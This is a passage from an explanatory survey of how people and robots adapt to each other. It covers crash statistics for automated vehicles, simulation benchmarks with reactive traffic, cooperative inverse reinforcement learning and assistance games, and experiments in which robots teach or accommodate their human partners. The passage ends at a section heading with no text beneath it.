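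The details make the cars look less at fault. In eight of the actual collisions, the Waymo had stopped at a traffic control or was slowing gradually, as any car would. In an August 2015 crash, a Google car slowed for a pedestrian, and then its safety driver braked as well. Google said the software alone might have braked less hard.

Counts like these also mean little without a comparison. A driver who never runs into anyone is the one struck in all her rear-end crashes, however few she has. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, made the comparison using crash reports that operators must file with the US government. In two-car rear-end crashes between human drivers, one car strikes and the other is struck, so the ratio of striking to struck is 1. For automated cars in the more serious rear-end crashes, Jang found a ratio of 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), meaning the automated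 car struck another about 12 times for every 100 times it was struck.

A low ratio can mean that the automated car seldom hits others or that others hit it unusually often, and only crash rates per mile can distinguish the two. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a news release from the US insurers' road-safety institute, covers about 50 million driverless miles, in which Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same places. They also rear-ended others 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often. Dividing 0.09 by 0.60 gives a ratio of 0.15, close to Jang's figure. The same ratio would result if Waymos hit others 70% less often and were hit twice as often.

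On this evidence, other drivers rear-end Waymos less often than they rear-end one another. The size of the difference is uncertain because the study had only 64 driverless crashes of all kinds. Waymo's own newer figures cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. Over that distance, its cars had 88 front-to-rear crashes with a reported injury, 48% fewer than the 169 expected of human drivers.

The company's table doesn't separate striking from being struck, but the split can be roughly estimated. About half of the 169, or 85, would be cases of being struck. If Jang's ratio applies to the 88, the Waymo was struck in about 79. So the reduction could come almost entirely from Waymos hitting other vehicles less often, while other drivers hit Waymos about as often as they hit anyone else. This doesn't contradict the 40% reduction in the insurers' study, because the definitions differ and the human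 figure here includes an upward correction for unreported injuries. Neither result supports the idea that robotaxis attract rear-end crashes.

Front-to-rear crashes can still give that impression because they make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected of human drivers. Their share is high because Waymo has reduced other kinds of crashes much more. For example, injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections are down 96%.

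The rate of rear-end crashes is a poor measure of how people react to robotaxis. It depends on both how the robotaxi brakes and how closely people follow, and the two effects can cancel out. If Waymos braked more abruptly than other cars but drivers had learned to keep their distance, the rate might look normal. Jang considers abrupt braking and finds no sign of it, because automated cars in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact less often than human-driven cars (52% against 65%). This is a weak test, since a driver following too closely could hit a hard-braking car before it stops.

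People also take advantage of robotaxis from in front, by pulling out, cutting in or stepping off the kerb because they expect the car to brake. When it does brake, there is no crash to report. The closest case in the crash data is a driver who turns across the path of an oncoming car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of serious crashes, includes three where another car turned left in front of a Waymo. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path make up a much smaller share of the total for driverless cars than for human drivers, between 0.23 and 0.46 times as large in Jang's main comparison. Either few people do this or the cars are good at avoiding those who do, and crash reports don't show which.

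### Traffic that cannot respond

Developers can look for the missing near misses in simulation, but only if the simulated people respond to the car. *Towards learning-based planning* describes the nuPlan benchmark. In nuPlan's non-reactive mode, the other road users only replay their recorded movements, so if the planner's car brakes where the recorded driver kept going, the car behind may drive into it.

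The failure at the four-way stop in 2009 would be unlikely to occur in such a simulator. The recorded drivers would cross when they did in the recording, however long the planner's car waited, and the junction would then be clear. Replay therefore fails to show one drawback of timid driving. It also fails to show the benefit of assertive driving, since no recorded driver will slow down to let the planner's car in.

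In the reactive mode, the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for how hard to accelerate. In its standard form, for two cars at the same speed, it is

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s\* / s)²]

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ the speed she would like, s the gap to the car ahead and s\* the gap she wants. Suppose a is 1 metre per second squared, and she is driving at 10 metres per second but would like to do 15, with a gap of 17 metres. If the gap is 30 metres, she speeds up by about 0.5 metres per second every second. If a car cuts in 12 metres ahead, she slows by about 1.2 metres per second every second. She now reacts to other vehicles, but she responds the same way the hundredth time as the first, and the same way to a robotaxi as to a bus.

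Planners that learn by imitating recorded drivers tend to score lower when the traffic reacts to them, as the *DriveMLP* comparison showed. *CaRL* (2025) ran 1,118 simulations with replayed traffic and 1,118 with reactive traffic. Diffusion Planner, another imitating planner, scored 7 points lower out of 100 in reactive traffic. PDM-Closed, which follows hand-written rules, stayed above 92 in both. The paper's own planner, also called CaRL, learns from a simple reward and scored 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in reactive traffic. The imitating planners had seen only replayed traffic in training, which would explain their drop.

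Part of the drop may be the fault of the simulated drivers, since IDM cars never leave the centre of their lane. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces them with vehicles controlled by a neural network trained on recordings, which can also steer slightly aside to avoid a conflict. The benchmark scored the same planners in both kinds of traffic:

| Who drives the tested car | Random scenes, IDM traffic | Random scenes, learned traffic | Hard scenes, IDM traffic | Hard scenes, learned traffic |
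|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded human's path | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| Diffusion Planner | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| IDM used as a planner | 72.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 57.5 |

In IDM traffic, a competent human driver's recorded path scores 7 points below a neural network on the random scenes, and only just above a planner that cannot steer around anything. The low score reflects the traffic more than her driving, because the people around her in the recording had probably made room in ways that IDM cars can't. With learned traffic, her path scores highest, partly because vehicles trained to move like those in the recordings will tend to leave it clear.

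Researchers now often test in more than one kind of traffic. *Driving is a Game* (2025) uses replayed cars, IDM cars and cars driven by SMART, the predictor that INTERACT also adapted. Researchers still use replay because it takes little compute and reproduces real movements almost perfectly as long as the tested car stays near the recorded path.

Learned traffic behaves most like real people but, like models trained on the pedestrian datasets, it responds to the tested car as if it were another person. A planner that yields to everyone loses points for slow progress. But each simulation starts from scratch, so the next simulated driver is no more likely to cut in front of it.

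## A person teaching a robot what she wants

A person teaching a robot changes her behaviour to help it, whereas drivers and pedestrians who react to a robot mostly do so for their own benefit. Suppose a woman wants a household robot to make her coffee. If she makes a cup as efficiently as she can while it watches, it won't learn where she keeps the spare beans, or what happens when someone leaves the pot on the hot plate. She would do better to show it these things, even though her coffee would take longer.

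Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that a person acts as though no robot were learning from her, so it leaves out how she might change her behavior to teach it. This is the non-reactive assumption again, which is easier to miss here because the robot is only watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) dropped it by treating teaching as a game in which the person and the robot are on the same side. The paper kept the fixed-reward assumption, so the person changes how she acts while what she wants stays the same.

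### The assistance game

Researchers now usually call this an assistance game. It has the same parts as the two-player game for cars and pedestrians, except that there is only one reward function:

robot's reward = human's reward = H(x, r, h; θ)

The game starts with a state x and the woman's parameters θ, drawn at random from a probability distribution that both players know. Only the woman sees θ, but both players see the state and each other's actions. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The best solution is the pair of policies with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

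The definition describes θ as "static" and includes no rule for how θ might change. The robot earns reward when the woman gets coffee, so it doesn't need to want coffee for itself. The definition doesn't require her to teach or the robot to learn, but both have a reason to, because a robot that knows θ earns more reward for both of them.

Fern and colleagues had already studied robots that help someone reach a hidden goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this earlier model treats the person as part of the robot's surroundings, so she has no reason to teach the robot.

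### Why the robot's belief is enough

Games with private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to track what the other might believe, including what the other believes about her. An assistance game is easier because the only private fact is θ, and the woman has seen everything the robot has seen, so she can work out what it believes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a POMDP with a single decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the woman a rule, such as "make tomatoes if you want soup and bread if you want a sandwich". She knows what she wants, so she can apply the rule. The coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies this way, so its best plan is also the best pair.

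In a POMDP, the best action depends only on the current probabilities of the hidden states. Here, those are the robot's probabilities for θ, because the robot and the coordinator have seen the same things. Two histories that lead to the same state and the same belief leave the players with the same problem, so they don't need to remember which history occurred.

But the robot can update its belief only if it knows which rule the woman is following. Bread means "sandwich" under the rule above, but it would mean "soup" under the opposite rule. The coordinator hands out the rules, but real people and robots have no coordinator.

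### Paperclips and staples

In the paper's main example, the woman acts once while the robot watches, and then the robot acts once on its own. She can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

In the paper, an expert makes whatever is worth most to her on her own turn. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above 0.5. One of each is equally good only if θ is exactly 0.5. If the robot expects an expert and sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5. It gets no further information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it then does best by acting as though θ were the mean of its belief, which is 0.25. At that value, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each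 are worth 50, so the robot makes staples.

Now suppose θ is really 0.49. The woman likes staples very slightly more than paperclips.

| She makes | Worth to her | Robot's estimate of θ | Robot makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 0.75 | 90 paperclips | 44.1 | 45.08 |

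She loses 0.02 in reward on her own turn by making one of each, but gains 4.1 on the robot's turn. Expert demonstration is therefore not her best response to a robot that expects it, which is the paper's central theorem. Even if the robot had known θ from the start, the total reward for both turns would have been only 51.02.

She should do this whenever the gain exceeds the cost. If θ is below 0.5, making one of each costs her 2(1 − θ) − 1 = 1 − 2θ. The robot then makes 50 of each instead of 90 staples, and she gains 50 − 90(1 − θ) = 90θ − 40. The two are equal when

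90θ − 40 = 1 − 2θ

which gives 92θ = 41, or θ = 41/92, about 0.446. By symmetry the upper threshold is 51/92, about 0.554. Between these values she makes one of each.

The robot would act the same way if it knew she was doing this. It would infer from two staples that θ is below 41/92, with a mean of 0.22 instead of 0.25, and would still make 90 staples. Its response to one of each wouldn't change either. Her policy and the robot's are best responses to each other, so they form an equilibrium.

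Her aims are the same in every row of the table. She still slightly prefers staples when she makes one of each, so a robot that reads her action literally would wrongly conclude that she has no preference. If she had made two staples the day before, the robot might even infer that her taste had changed, when she had only started teaching.

The example proves that teaching can help, but the gain here is small. Averaged over all values of θ, the total rises from 69 to about 69.3, because for most values the robot can already work out what to make from the expert's choice. The gain also depends on the robot having different options from hers. On the conference's page of reviews of the paper (NIPS, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2016), a reviewer asks whether the result would hold if they had the same options. In this example it wouldn't, because if the robot could make only 45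 of each, in proportion to her own options, she would have no reason to depart from expert behaviour.

### Demonstrations on a grid

In a second test of the idea, the person and the robot have the same actions. A simulated person steers a robot around a grid for a while, then the robot starts again from a random square and moves on its own. The reward on each square depends on how close the square is to several landmarks, and θ gives the value of each landmark, from −1 to 1. The robot learns with a standard form of IRL.

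Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two demonstrators, an expert and an instructive one. The expert collects as much reward as she can on her own path. The instructive demonstrator works out how much time, on average, a robot that knew the true θ would spend near each landmark. She then picks a path that balances her own reward against how closely the path matches those averages. In the paper's illustration, the expert goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns little about anywhere else. The instructive demonstrator visits both good areas.

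*The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reports averages over 500 random values of θ for a grid with three landmarks and 500 for one with ten. With three landmarks, instructive demonstration cut regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true θ, from 11.3 to 0.2. With ten, it cut regret from 16.1 to 4.3, but the error in the robot's estimate of the reward fell much less, from 15.3 to 13.3. The robot seems to have learned enough to act well without learning θ accurately.

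These gains are much larger than those in the office-supplies example, but both demonstrators were programs, and the instructive one had an exact model of how the robot learned. Another NIPS reviewer asked whether the results came from using only one demonstration. That may well be part of the reason, since an expert giving several demonstrations from different starting squares would probably have shown the robot more than one good area.

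The researchers also varied β, the coefficient in the noisily rational model that sets how rational the robot expects the demonstrator to be. Regret was lowest at intermediate values. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing. One that expected perfection also did badly, because many values of θ then predict the same path, so the demonstrator has no way to show the robot which one is right.

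### A faster algorithm

The coordinator's problem grows quickly because a rule assigns the woman an action for every possible θ. Suppose she has four actions. With two possible recipes, there are 4² = 16 rules, and with five there are 4⁵ = 1,024. The coordinator can combine each rule with any of the robot's actions.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid searching through the rules. Planning programs of this kind consider one robot plan at a time, and a plan already says how the robot will respond to whatever the woman does. Since she knows θ, the program can calculate her best action directly for each θ. Let Q(h) be the expected value, for a given θ, of doing h and letting the robot carry on with its plan. Then

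value of the plan = reward now + γ × max over h of Q(h)

where γ is the discount factor. A Bellman update is a step like this one, which calculates the value of a situation from the values of the situations that can follow it. The new version makes each step cheaper by a factor equal to the number of rules, and the result is still optimal.

In a cooking game with two ingredients, the standard method took 4.4 seconds with two recipes and 395 seconds with three, and it ran out of memory with four. The new method took 0.11 seconds with three recipes and 0.31 seconds with six. These are still small problems compared with the game in *AssistanceZero* (2025), which has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

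The change also makes it possible to drop the assumption that the woman never makes a mistake. The program replaces the best Q(h) with an average, weighted by how likely she is to take each action:

value of the plan = reward now + γ × sum over h of P(h) Q(h)

P(h) can be any rule that depends on the Q values, such as the noisily rational model. The person still takes the robot's future behaviour into account, but imperfectly.

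In one version of the game, a sandwich needs two units of bread and one of meat, while soup needs one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. The robot starts with meat, which both recipes need. An expert who wants soup could begin with any ingredient, so if she begins with bread, the robot can't be sure what she wants. In the best joint solution, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Someone cooking alone would never gain by waiting, but here waiting lets the robot infer that she wants a sandwich. In simulation, pairs using this solution always made the right recipe, while pairs using standard IRL failed up to half the time.

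It would be easy to credit the robot for this difference. Malik and colleagues also ran every combination of simulated person and robot, with four recipes, and most of the difference came from the person. The robots in this table both assumed that she made no mistakes:

| How the person actually behaved | Robot expecting a teacher | Robot expecting an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Taught, without mistakes | 100% | 100% |
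| Taught, with mistakes | 96% | 97% |
| Worked as an expert, without mistakes | 74% | 70% |
| Worked as an expert, with mistakes | 36% | 38% |

The robot's expectations about the person made almost no difference to how often the pair made the right recipe, except when it expected a mistake-prone expert. In that case, the pair succeeded only about 75% of the time, even when the person taught.

The 2016 paper had no human participants, which a NIPS reviewer criticized. Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots. The researchers described one as a "student" that expected teaching and the other as an "observer" that would just watch. Overall, people succeeded only slightly more often with the student (p = 0.08). They did clearly better with the student when there were five possible recipes, but no better when there were two, three or four. Ten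 of the 12 people preferred the student.

The descriptions could have influenced those preferences. Each person also did only one task per robot at each level of difficulty, and ten of the 12 had technical backgrounds. The most useful finding may be that many participants said they behaved much the same way with both robots. One said she picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible, whichever robot she was working with.

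### Misreading a teacher

If people teach anyway, a robot that expects teaching should be able to learn more from them, but it may also mistake ordinary behaviour for teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compared the two possible misunderstandings. They call a person literal if she simply does the task, and a robot literal if it assumes she does. A robot that assumes she is teaching is often called pragmatic.

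Suppose a robot knows that it may use the pavement and starts with even odds on whether it may also cross the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes each route half the time, while a teacher always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot then sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, lowers its probability that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, lowers it to zero.

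If the person is in fact a teacher, the literal robot's conclusion is too weak, but its best guess is still right. If she is literal and grass is allowed, the pragmatic robot is certain of something false half the time. Milli and Dragan prove that this imbalance holds in every game where the two players share a reward:

teacher, pragmatic robot ≥ teacher, literal robot ≥ literal person, literal robot ≥ literal person, pragmatic robot

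The proof has one step for each inequality sign. The pragmatic robot is the best response to a teacher, so no other robot does better with her. A teacher, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The literal robot is the best response to a literal person. So mistaking a literal person for a teacher is never better than mistaking a teacher for a literal person, and can be much worse.

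They then tested both robots on demonstrations that other researchers had recorded from 60 people. Each person walked through a grid with tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the person two points. Half of the people were told only about earning points. The other half were also told that a second person would watch their demonstration, and that they would earn a bonus for whatever points this learner later scored. People in this second group often visited several safe colours or looped over the same safe tiles.

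As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. But the pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one with teachers, though that difference was not significant. This was surprising because the pragmatic robot was clearly better with teachers in simulation.

One explanation is that not everyone teaches. The teaching model described 70% of the teaching group better than the literal model did, and the literal model was better for the rest. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, which was still higher than the literal robot's. Real teachers must therefore also differ from the model in ways the researchers had not identified.

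A better model of people might not fix this. Suppose three people want A and six want B, and each gives one demonstration. Of those who want A, two give demonstration 1 and one gives demonstration 2. Of those who want B, two give demonstration 2 and four give demonstration 3. An accurate model matches these frequencies, while a worse one reverses them for B, with four people giving demonstration 2 and two giving demonstration 3. Only demonstration 2 is given by people from both groups. If the robot starts out treating A and B as equally likely and then sees demonstration 2, it still finds them equally likely under the accurate model, but favours B two to one under the worse model. Two of the three people who gave demonstration 2 did want B, so the robot guesses better with the worse model.

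This shows that predicting people well and inferring what they want are different skills. But the example depends on the robot's starting odds being wrong. If those odds had reflected that twice as many people want B, the accurate model would also have favoured B two to one. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach, which may mean making them simpler, instead of having them assume more about the teacher.

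Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the pragmatic robot on different grounds, arguing that it gives the person more control. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

Suppose the robot starts with a 25% probability that the woman wants the wide shape. If she does, she puts her block at the side. A literal robot reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would also have done this half the time, and raises the probability to

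0.25 × 1 / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts its block on top. If she puts her own block on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side. She gets the tall shape either way. The same happens whenever the robot starts below one third, however rational it thinks she is.

A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would have started on top, because that leaves no doubt about the goal. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean that she wants the wide shape. Either order is equally good for building the tall shape, so she loses nothing by starting with the clearer one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that whenever people can signal their goals unambiguously without doing the task any worse, one round of such reasoning gives the best possible joint solution, and a robot can compute it about as easily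 as if it already knew the goal.

They had no human participants, and their example still obeys the ranking from 2019. If a quarter of people really do want the wide shape, the pairs build the right shape this often:

| | Person teaches | Person is literal |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 100% | 62.5% |
| Literal robot | 75% | 75% |

The pragmatic robot gets the shape wrong whenever a literal person wants the tall shape but happens to start at the side. On these figures, it is the better choice if more than a third of people teach. The percentages don't reflect whether people can work around a robot's mistakes. Someone who gets the wrong shape from the pragmatic robot can start on top next time, but no move will get the wide shape from the literal robot. This is a good argument for the pragmatic robot if people use it often enough to learn how it interprets their moves, but a weaker one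 if they use it only once.

### Agreeing on a code

In the block example, both players can work out the code for themselves by starting from what an expert would do. In other games, they have nothing to start from. Hadfield-Menell describes a robot that learns in an area without lava and then must choose between a place with lava and one without. The person is equally likely to like lava or to dislike it just as strongly. In the training area, two paths are equally good for her either way.

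If she picks a path at random, the robot learns nothing about whether she likes lava and can only guess. If the robot ignores her path, she has no reason to choose carefully. Together, these behaviors form an equilibrium, though a poor one. If both take the left path to mean that she likes lava, the robot always chooses correctly. The robot also does so if both take it to mean that she dislikes lava. But if she means one thing by the left path and the robot takes it to mean the other, the robot goes to the lava exactly when she wants it to stay away.

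Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that calculating the best pair of policies assumes someone can program both the person and the robot, which they called "clearly infeasible in reality".

A person and a robot that work together many times might develop a code as they go. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a game with many rounds. In each round, the person sees her current θ and acts, and the assistant sees only her action and responds. The researchers give each player a learning algorithm and prove that, over time, the pair's average reward reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No fast algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are the same.

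Under the guarantee, halving the average shortfall can take about 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the players start with a shared code that links sequences of her actions to the assistant's policies. The assistant learns the reward after every round, whereas the robot in the cooking game sees only what the person does.

The greatest difficulty is the person's half of the method. She has to calculate a good pair of policies from all her past preferences, follow her own policy in the pair, and change the pair rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. The proof shows that two programs could learn to coordinate this way, but people are unlikely to follow such a procedure.

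In this game θ can change from round to round, which relaxes the fixed-reward assumption. But the whole sequence of preferences is set before the first round, so the assistant can't affect it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove fundamental limits on learning to assist when preferences can depend on what happened in earlier rounds, as they might for someone who talks to a chat assistant every day.

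## A person learning what a robot can do while clearing a table

In an assistance game, the robot has to learn the reward, which the person already knows. But a person working with an unfamiliar robot doesn't know what it can do. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis and three co-authors built a robot that takes into account what its partner hasn't yet learned about its abilities when it plans, and sometimes fails on purpose to teach her about them.

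A woman and a robot arm clear the same table several times. She puts two cups in a blue bin, and the robot can move two bottles to a red bin. She doesn't know about two of the robot's limitations. It has no information about where a green bin stands, so when it reaches for the nearer bottle, it may hit the green bin and push the blue bin, with the cups in it, off the table. It also can't lift the farther bottle while that bottle is full of water, because its motors aren't strong enough when the arm is fully extended. She could prevent both problems by moving a bin and emptying the bottle, but at first she has no reason to do either.

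The score for each round is the number of objects in the bins at the end:

| Robot's action | She clears the cups | She also moves a bin | She also moves a bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the nearer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The robot has this table of numbers, and the woman has a mistaken copy. In each round the robot moves first by choosing a row, and she makes the best response according to her copy. At the start, she clears the cups whatever the robot does. Each time the robot chooses a row, she learns its true numbers with probability α and otherwise learns nothing. She never forgets a row she has learned. Seeing the robot knock a bin off the table can teach her to move the bin, but not to empty the bottle.

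This model makes neither the non-reactive nor the fixed-reward assumption, although arguably only the woman's beliefs about the robot change, not her wish for a clear table. A planner that treated her copy of the reward function as permanent would have the robot do nothing in every round, because doing nothing scores 2, the most it could get with a partner who only ever clears the cups.

### When a bad round pays for itself

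A smaller example shows when teaching is worthwhile. Row A always gives a reward of 5. Row B gives 0 until the woman learns it and 10 afterwards, and α is 0.5. Suppose she learns only after acting, and the robot can then tell whether she has learned.

With two rounds to play, a robot that starts with B earns nothing in the first round. Half the time she learns, and the robot earns 10 in the second round. Otherwise it goes back to A and earns 5. The average total is 7.5, compared with 10 for playing A twice. With three rounds, starting with B earns 20 if she learns and 10 if she doesn't, so the average is 15, the same as playing A every round. With four rounds, starting with B earns 30 or 15, for an average of 22.5, compared with 20 for playing A every round.

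In a fixed-reward planner's model, B always earns 0 points, so the planner never reveals B. Over ten rounds it would collect 50 points, while a robot that started with B would collect 80 on average.

The researchers considered three versions of the game. The woman may learn a row as soon as she sees the robot begin it, before she acts, in which case the robot can tell from that round's score. She may learn it only after acting, with the robot finding out before the next round by asking her or reading her expression. Or she may learn after acting without the robot noticing, so that it has to play the row again to see how she responds. The timing makes a large difference in the example:

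| Rounds | A every time | B first, she learns before acting | B first, she learns after acting and the robot can tell | B first, she learns after acting and the robot can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 15 | 21.25 | 15 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 30.6 | 22.5 | 21.25 |

Whether the robot can tell what she has learned also affects how hard the best plan is to compute. If it can't, each row can be in one of three conditions: not yet played, played and possibly learned, or definitely learned. With m robot actions there are 3^m combinations, which is 27 for the three rows of the table-clearing task but about 3.5 billion for a robot with 20 actions.

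The calculation is much easier if the robot can tell whether the person has learned a row. The researchers proved that under the best plan, once she has learned a row, the robot keeps playing the best row she knows until the end. In his dissertation, Nikolaidis explains the idea informally: a row that gives up reward at first but has a high reward later is best played as early as possible, to leave time to benefit from it. In the example, playing A once and then switching to B would average 20 points over four rounds, compared with 22.5 for starting with B. The best plan therefore never delays a worthwhile lesson.

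The program then only has to consider situations in which she has learned nothing. With n rounds left, their value is

V(n) = max over rows of [before + α(n − 1) × after + (1 − α) V(n − 1)]

where "before" and "after" are what the row pays before and after she learns it. The program works backwards from the last round and compares m rows at each step, so the computing time grows in proportion to m times the number of rounds.

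### Sixty people and a full bottle

The researchers recruited 60 people on a university campus, and each cleared the table three times with a real robot arm. They set α to 0.9 and compared the partial model just described, in which people learn only the row they see, with a model of complete adaptation, in which a person could learn the whole table at once from playing either bottle row. For some participants, the robot had to infer from their actions what they had learned. For others, the experimenter asked after each round what they would do next time and typed in whether they had learned.

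The robot with the partial model tried to lift both bottles in the first round, even though its model predicted a score of 0. It expected to score 3.6 in the second round and 3.96 in the third, for a total of 7.56. The robot with the complete model started with the nearer bottle, because that would score 1 instead of 0 and, according to its model, teach people just as much about the full bottle. It tried to lift both bottles in the second and third rounds.

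Teams with the partial model scored 42% more when the robot had to infer what people had learned, and 52% more when the experimenter told it. The effect of the learning model was significant (F(1, 56) = 18.58, p < 0.001), while telling the robot what people had learned made no significant difference. The main reason for the higher scores is that, in the second round, six of ten people whose robot had started with the nearer bottle and had to infer what they knew didn't empty the other bottle, because they had not seen the robot fail to lift it.

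If people learned only the row they saw, the complete-model robot should have averaged about 4.6 points, and the partial model's advantage should have been 64%. The actual advantage was smaller, partly because some people emptied the bottle without any lesson. Three of the eleven people in the partial-model group did so in the first round, saying there was enough time. By the second round, 73% of this group were emptying the bottle, fewer than the 90% assumed in the model, and by the third round everyone was.

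The comparison leaves out the robot most relevant to the fixed-reward assumption, one built to assume that people never learn. It would have done nothing for three rounds, and the team would have scored 6. By the model's numbers, this is worse than failing on purpose (7.56) but better than the complete-adaptation policy (4.6). Overestimating how much people learn can therefore lower the score more than assuming they learn nothing.

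The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. A failed attempt at both bottles scores 0 even when the woman has moved the bin and her two cups are presumably still in it. Counting those cups would have raised the complete-model robot's score, because its partners had a reason to move the bin by the second round.

Participants learned from the failure and also from the experimenter, who told them that the motors had exceeded their torque limits and briefly explained how torque depends on distance and force. Some participants might not have worked out the problem just from seeing that the arm wasn't moving.

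The researchers also simulated both policies on random payoff tables to test how general the result was beyond one table-clearing task. The partial model did better over a wide range of game lengths, but its advantage shrank in very long games because the simulated people eventually learned the true payoffs under either policy.

### Leading, following or deciding case by case

In the table-clearing model, a person who knows the payoffs always acts on them. In practice, some people go along with a robot's plan and others insist on their own. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) describes a robot that estimates which kind of person it is working with. In the main task, a person and a robot called HERB carry a table through a door. It is better for the robot to face the door because its sensor then has a clear view, but the person doesn't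 know this and may start turning the table the other way. If the person and the robot turn it in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

The bounded-memory model assumes that a person follows one of a few plans and remembers only the last few steps. From those steps she works out which plan the robot seems to be following. Her adaptability is the probability that she then switches to that plan. The model's name reflects Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that people often lack the time and mental capacity for perfectly rational decisions.

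The robot doesn't know her adaptability at first, so it treats five values as equally likely: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Its initial estimate is therefore a 50% chance that she will switch to its plan. If they disagree and she keeps to her own plan, the lower values become more likely. Ignoring occasional random actions, the estimate falls to 25% after one refusal and 17% after two. If she had switched the first time, it would have risen to 75%. The robot starts with the plan it considers better and adopts hers once insisting no longer seems worthwhile. Formally, this is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) in which her adaptability is the hidden part of the state.

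The length of the memory mattered. In a pilot study with 30 people, the model assumed that people remembered one step. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot kept switching to each other's plan at the same moment. When someone then returned to her original plan, the robot inferred that she was following its lead, because it had just switched to that plan itself. With a memory of three steps, the robot could recognize that she was being stubborn.

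In the main study, 69 people worked with HERB online by clicking buttons and watching videos. The researchers nudged them towards the worse plan and left out anyone who preferred the better one from the start. In the end, 57% of people used the better plan with the robot that estimated adaptability, compared with 26% with a robot that swapped roles with people to learn their preference (p = 0.036). A third robot always followed the better plan, so everyone had to adopt it to finish.

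People rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than the insistent one (p = 0.048), but were not significantly more satisfied with their performance or the collaboration. The trust result is weak evidence, since it would not be significant after correcting for testing all three statements. The comments were more informative, as a fifth of those who worked with the insistent robot complained about how it was designed or programmed.

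Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, repeated the comparison with a real robot arm that people steered with a joystick. Only the robot moves anything, so a robot rewarded only for the task could ignore the joystick. The researchers therefore added a penalty for disagreement. The robot earned 11 points for reaching its preferred bottle and 10 for reaching the other, and lost 0.32 for each step on which it and the person were clearly aiming for different bottles. Three such steps use up almost the whole one-point gain. The robot would accept a short disagreement with someone who might change her mind, but not a long one with someone who wouldn't.

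Fifty-one people each cleared the table three times with one of three robots:

| Robot | People | Reached the robot's preferred bottle | Trust in the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the person | 17 | 2 people, at least once | Highest |
| Leads or follows, depending on the person | 16 | 12 people, at least once | 3.94 out of 5 |
| Always leads | 18 | Everyone, every time | Lowest |

People trusted the adaptive robot significantly more than the one that always led (p = 0.010). It was not rated significantly lower than the robot that always followed, but with groups of 16 and 17 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

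The trust comparison has another problem. The researchers told people who worked with the adaptive or the obedient robot that "the robot has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They don't report warning people whose robot always led, even though that robot ignored inputs most. Some of the distrust may have come from surprise, or from thinking the joystick was broken.

### People who wait for the robot to give way

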